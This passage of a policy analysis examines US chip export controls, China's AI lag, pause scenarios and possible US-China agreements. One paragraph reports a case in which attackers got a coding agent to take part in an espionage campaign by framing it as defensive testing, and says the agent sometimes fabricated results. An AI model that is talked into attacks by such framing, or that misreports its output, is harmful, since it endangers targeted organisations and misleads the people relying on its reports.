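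Effective compute depends on both efficiency and the number of chips, and this finding covers only efficiency. If efficiency keeps tripling every year in China but the number of chips stays the same, the lag still grows by seven months a year. The study is a good reason to doubt that controls will stop Chinese innovation, but a developer also needs chips to turn innovations into leading models.

The controls may even have encouraged Chinese developers to share more. If one company publishes a method that works, others don't have to use scarce chips to discover it. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied public software projects related to language models to work on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. These increases are small, and their timing doesn't prove that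 the policies caused them. China had also promoted open-source software since at least 2015, long before the chip ban.

### A rough estimate of the controls' share

The model can also convert a higher price for compute into months. Suppose a Chinese developer has a fixed budget and the controls make each operation *c* times as expensive. It can then buy *c* times less compute, which adds

ln c / ln G

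to its lag. The table uses G = 13.8.

| How the developer gets compute | Cost compared with an American buyer | Extra lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Rents abroad at the market price | About the same | None |
| Buys smuggled chips | 1.5 to 2 times | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Buys the best legal chips after the H200 decision | 2.57 times | 4.3 |
| Rents B300s inside China, as in the Qingyang documents | About 4.5 times | 6.9 |
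| Buys the best legal chips before the H200 decision | 5.16 times | 7.5 |

The figures for legal chips are gaps in performance per dollar calculated by Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the range for smuggled chips comes from Epoch. Most large developers have probably used several of these sources. A reasonable guess is that chip restrictions account for two to five months of these developers' lag, out of a measured average of seven months. The rest would be the delay from smaller budgets, late access to methods and weaker data, minus whatever time distillation saved.

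The estimate is too low if developers can't buy enough chips at any price, and too high if Beijing's restrictions caused much of the extra cost. It also covers only the past, and the controls could account for more of the lag in 2027 because the November 2026 rule makes it harder to rent chips abroad, which was the cheapest way to get them.

McGuire argues that relaxing the controls would help Chinese developers close the gap. He estimates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. China had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei is producing roughly 900,000 more in 2026, so the exports would about double China's total. Under the model, that would cut the lag by about three months, and only money, know-how or many more chips could close the rest.

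### Why a shortage hurts experiments and inference most

A developer short of chips can give its most important training run priority, so the shortage falls mainly on everything else. If an American company has 100 units of compute and uses 20 for the final training run of its new model, it has 80 left for experiments and for serving users. A Chinese company with 25 units that also uses 20 to train a model of the same size has five left. That is a sixteenth of what the American company has for experiments and users, although the Chinese company has a quarter as much compute in total.

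Those other uses normally take most of the compute. Cunningham estimates that the final run takes a fifth or less of a development programme's compute. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can copy methods from the leaders. A published paper may show that a method works in one model, but other developers have to test it with their own data and model designs, often at several sizes. A developer that runs fewer experiments finds fewer improvements and discovers mistakes later.

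Demand for inference grows with the number of users, and reinforcement learning adds to it. The newest chips are especially good at inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A country that can't buy the newest chips misses part of that improvement, so its inference capacity may fall behind faster than its total compute.

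But Chinese chips do best at inference. One of Nvidia's GB300s does the work of three to five of Huawei's Ascends in inference, and of eight to ten in frontier training. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham calculates that the Huawei chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, and estimates demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion. The chips could process more with the smaller V4-Flash. Chips from Cambricon and other Chinese makers can also take over smaller jobs. Cambricon shipped about 142,000 chips in 2025.

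Large experiments are harder to move to Chinese chips because they require the same kind of training as the final model. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run of K3's size in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while 50,000 GB300s could in theory do it in about five. If the final run is a fifth of the total work and the rest runs at the same speed, the whole programme would take eight months on the Ascends and less than four weeks on the GB300s.

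## Whether a supplier club without China can meet its aims

China lags the American frontier by roughly 4 to 12 months. The low figure is close to Kimi K3's lag at release, and the high figure is about how long Chinese developers would need to match the American models of November 2026 if recent rates of progress hold. The members of a supplier club might want that time to keep a dangerous capability out of China, to slow down for safety without losing their lead, to build a lasting advantage, or to bring China into an agreement. A few months are enough for some of these aims and far too short for others.

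### Keeping a dangerous capability out of China

Keeping a capability out of China for good would take a lag that never ends. Chip controls can't supply one, because any fixed level of performance takes less compute each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as the model in the previous section assumes, matching K3 two years after its release would take a ninth of the compute that K3 probably took:

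2.1 × 10²⁵ / 3² ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than DeepSeek used to train V3 on 2,048 chips. To prevent such a run, the club would have to keep a few thousand chips out of an entire country.

CSIS thinks the controls can still play a critical role, but only if they prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. In early 2025 it judged that on both counts controls could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them." The smuggling estimates since then suggest that CSIS was right about these limits, and perhaps still too optimistic.

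Delay is still useful where defenders can remove the danger in the meantime. Clark reports that the UK's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models and concluded that "cyber defenders have a short window to prepare" before others get today's best hacking abilities without the safeguards. During that time, companies can use the strongest American models to find and repair weaknesses in their software. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Four months may be enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but many organisations take much longer to repair their systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI already finds holes faster than organisations can close them. Defenders could do less in a few months against a model that helped someone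 make a biological weapon.

China can also use AI models built elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tricked Anthropic's coding agent into taking part by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though the operators had to check its output because it sometimes fabricated results. A few of the intrusions succeeded. A ban on chip exports doesn't prevent this kind of access. Preventing it depends on how well American developers know their customers and monitor what they do.

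### Open weights and foreign buyers

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so a capability that reaches China may soon reach everyone else. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model. Any group that could rent a few dozen linked chips could then run a model that had completed a simulated attack on a company network. For people outside China, the total delay is China's lag plus the wait for the weights, and K3's 11-day wait added little to it.

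Clark argues that most AI policy ideas assume a few companies can block requests or check who their users are. Publishing a model's weights removes that control. Clark's company sells closed models, so it has an interest in making this argument, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Beijing, unlike a supplier club, has authority over what Chinese companies publish. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft could restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). K3 and Qwen3.8-Max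 both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

The draft might not end the publication of weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft simplifies licensing for open-source exports and exempts technology that is already public. The draft also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps. Developers could easily stay below a limit on parameters, much as Nvidia stayed below the American limits on chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The draft's effect will depend largely on what Chinese officials count as a world-leading capability. If they interpret the term strictly, Beijing's rules would do more to stop dangerous models from spreading than any chip restrictions the club could impose.

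Foreign demand for Chinese models also weakens the exclusion. AsiaOne reports that these models have gained ground abroad since R1 because they are cheap and have become more capable. If Beijing limited foreign access to them, costs would probably rise for many businesses, according to The Straits Times.

An American company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own Nvidia chips isn't limited by China's chip shortage. Data centres inside the club then run models from the same developers the club denies chips to. Free downloads earn those developers little money directly, so they don't fund much new compute in China. But they build the developers' reputation, attract outside engineers who improve the models, and bring in some customers who later pay for the hosted version.

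Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home was one of three hard questions facing Washington after K3's release. A ban would raise costs for companies that use these models. It would also deepen a split in the American industry, where supporters of open models blame Anthropic in particular for pushing the government towards closed ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied in July that he objects to selling chips to China, not to open models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

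Allied countries have a further reason to keep Chinese models available. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small and middle-sized states use open-weight models as a hedge against another cutoff, and many of the best are Chinese. A club that wants its members to avoid Chinese models would have to guarantee them access to American ones.

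### Slowing down for safety

Even the shortest measured lag between US and Chinese models is long enough for ordinary testing. Anthropic's employees used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch, and the company could have doubled that time without a Chinese developer catching up. If developers stopped training stronger models until they understood the current ones better, they would use up much more of the lead.

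Amodei wants AI companies to slow down and still keep their lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes an essay of 12 September in which Amodei argued that the AI industry must slow itself down. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The slowdown and the restrictions fit together because a company that slows down gives up part of its lead, and denying chips to its rivals lengthens that lead.

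China's foreign ministry rejected the proposal, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the proposal to fear of competition. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese rivals, though it would also lose something by slowing down.

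Suppose that the club is 8 months ahead and its members stop making stronger models for 6. Their remaining lead is

M = L − s × P

where L is the lead before the pause, P is the length of the pause, and s is China's speed during the pause compared with the club's normal speed. If China advances at the club's normal speed, s = 1 and the lead shrinks to 8 − 6 = 2 months. The table varies the lead and the speed.

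| Lead before a six-month pause | China slows down (s = 0.75) | China keeps the usual pace (s = 1) | China speeds up (s = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −0.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| 8 months | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

A negative number means that China overtakes the club before the pause ends. The members wouldn't know which row described their situation. If every lead between 4 and 12 months is equally likely and China keeps the usual pace, they have a one in four chance of losing the lead during a six-month pause. To be 95 per cent sure of staying ahead, they would have to resume within about 4.4 months.

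How fast China catches up depends partly on what the members do. If their researchers keep publishing and their papers save Chinese developers six weeks of work, the members' lead shrinks by six weeks. But a follower close to the frontier has fewer models better than its own to distil and fewer new methods to copy, so it may slow down. The members could encourage this by delaying the release of their newest models, because Chinese developers can't distil a model that only its developer can use.

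The members would also have to judge China's progress while they waited. K3 surprised many people in Washington, according to Chow, even though Moonshot published it openly. If Beijing restricts foreign access to its best models, including unreleased ones, outsiders will find it harder to measure China's lag when they most need to know it.

A pause in training doesn't have to stop the construction of data centres. In the growth estimates used earlier, compute grows 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so compute contributes

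ln 4.6 / ln 13.8 ≈ 58 per cent

of the frontier's growth. Members that kept installing chips during a six-month pause could therefore regain up to three and a half months of progress soon after they resumed. This would protect their lead, but the sudden jump would give safety researchers little time to study the models in between, which was the purpose of the pause.

Without such a jump, the club can rebuild its lead only by advancing faster than China. If Chinese compute stopped growing, the lead would grow by about seven months a year, and the club would need about ten months to regain the six months it had lost. If Chinese compute kept growing as fast as the club's, the lead would stay at two months, and the members could not take another long pause without falling behind China.

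On these figures, a club could plan on a pause of about four months. A six-month pause would be risky, and a pause of a year or more would probably let China overtake the members unless China also agreed to pause.

### Turning a lead into a lasting advantage

Amodei's January 2025 essay on export controls suggested that even a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems can eventually help to build better ones. If they speed up research, the same lead in months becomes a larger gap in capability. When the frontier advances by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an eight-month lead equals about 9 points. At twice that pace, it would equal about 19. The pace has increased before, and at the rate of progress before reasoning models, an eight-month lead equalled only 4 points.

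Even with a wider gap in capability, China would still reach each level eight months later, so it would not yet be excluded. The lag itself would grow only if the leader sped up more than the follower, which a shortage of chips in China could cause. AI systems need chips to do research, so a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of them. In the previous section's example, a Chinese company with a quarter of an American company's compute had only a sixteenth as much left for experiments and users after training its main model.

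Sixteen times as many AI researchers would make progress less than sixteen times as fast, because many projects have to wait for the results of others. If they only doubled the American company's speed, the Chinese company would need a year to make the progress the American company makes in six months, so the lag would grow by six months every year.

The argument has several weaknesses. Discovering a method may require a thousand copies of a model, but another company can use the method as soon as it reads the paper. American developers already publish much less than they did in 2019 and could keep more of their discoveries secret, but other companies can still learn some of these discoveries from how a model behaves and from staff who change jobs.

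Chinese developers also have AI models that can do research. Clark describes two examples from Moonshot's K3. The model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a GPU, which matches or outperforms established tools on the benchmarks it supports. In a separate 48-hour run without human help, K3 designed a chip to run a very small model. Moonshot chose these examples to advertise K3, and Clark notes that nothing suggests the company used the compiler to train K3. The examples are still evidence that a developer some months behind the leaders can automate part of its research.

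It's also unclear how much the number of copies matters. If experiments on large clusters are the bottleneck, adding AI researchers will leave them waiting more of the time. That would weaken the argument about copies but would not help China much, because large experiments need the chips it lacks. If ideas are the bottleneck, Huawei's chips become more useful, since they are best at running finished models.

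The record since 2022 offers little evidence that exclusion produces a lasting advantage. Chow wrote in July 2026 that some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in 2022, and that it had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Both figures are weak, since the first was a guess and the second relied on tests that made K3 look better than it was. Alibaba also owns Chow's newspaper. But Epoch's measurements don't show the Chinese lag growing between early 2025 and July 2026 either. The argument for exclusion fits only the autumn of 2026, when American models improved unusually fast while Chinese developers lost rented chips and some of their access to American models. If that continued for another year or two, it would be good evidence that exclusion works, but a few months could easily be a temporary jump like earlier ones.

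### Leverage or self-reliance

A club that wants to bargain with China can succeed even if Chinese models lag only slightly behind the frontier, provided that the Chinese government wants the chips more than it objects to the inspections and limits. It also has to believe that the club would keep supplying them. Belfield treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining every institution he proposes.

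Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips enough to have paid several times the American price for Blackwells, and Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will stay far behind Nvidia in output. An offer of unlimited legal chips would therefore be valuable for years.

The Chinese government has been less eager, and in early November 2026 it was still holding up about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. A better offer might work if the government is bargaining for newer chips, but if it puts self-reliance first, the club is withholding chips the government is prepared to do without.

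American chip restrictions have probably strengthened China's wish for self-reliance, though they did not create it. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that his worries about China's lack of advanced chip production had eased. According to CSIS, he said he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the whole chip supply chain by 2028. Ren had reason to sound confident, because Huawei depends on Xi's support, and the forecasts for memory chips make the target look optimistic. But each step towards the target reduces what China would gain from joining, so a club that wants to trade chips for an agreement has a reason to make its offer early.

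Washington has also made such an offer hard to believe by repeatedly changing its rules on chip sales. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, so a president might be unable to keep a promise to sell them. Washington asked for a share of the proceeds in return for allowing H20 and H200 sales, but not for any commitment on AI safety.

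China can withhold goods of its own. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals required for many high-tech products, in response to American tariffs. The White House was still trying to bring shipments back to normal in September 2026, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). A supplier club's members would have to consider which imports they might lose.

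Beijing's proposed export controls on its own AI models can support either side of this argument. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in an Associated Press report carried by PBS News that the controls can be seen as a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies. If so, denying China technology has led it to restrict its own. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. It also says it wants to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. If that concern is sincere, China has a reason to agree to some limits even without an offer of chips.

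### Limits that bind China directly

Some people argue that any limit on frontier AI must bind China directly, and the lag strongly supports their view. If a club's members agree not to build models above a certain level, Chinese developers will reach that level 4 to 12 months later. The members must then abandon the limit or fall behind. Denying chips can postpone this choice, but a limit that has to last for years needs a promise from China.

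Belfield wants the allied partnership to exclude China at the start, but the last phase of his plan consists of agreements with adversaries. The disagreement with him is therefore largely about whether the club should build a lead before negotiating or negotiate now, while China still has few advanced chips of its own.

The United States and China have already made some modest agreements on AI, but none limits what either may train. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,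 Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the summit he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Trump and Xi met three days after Washington issued its rule on rented chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes AI chips and export controls as unresolved disputes. Denying China chips evidently didn't prevent limited cooperation, but there is no public sign that it led to the cooperation either, since neither government has said it traded chips for these promises.

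At present Washington is at least as much of an obstacle to binding rules as Beijing. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position, because slower progress at the frontier helps the country that is behind. But leverage over China can't produce an agreement that the American government doesn't want.

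A treaty would also need a limit that inspectors can check, and compute is the obvious choice. Belfield notes that 10²⁶ operations has become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. On the estimates above, training K3 took about a fifth of that, so a rule at this threshold would not have covered it, even though it can break into a weakly defended network. A lower threshold would cover such models, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller clusters.

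Past chip restrictions have made China's chips harder to track. If China had bought its chips legally, a registry could list them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and no exporter has a reliable record of where those chips are now. A training run the size of V4-Pro's would need about 1 per cent of them for two to three months, which would be easy to hide. A run at the 10²⁶ threshold would need about a tenth of them, and a run ten times larger would need nearly all of them working together.
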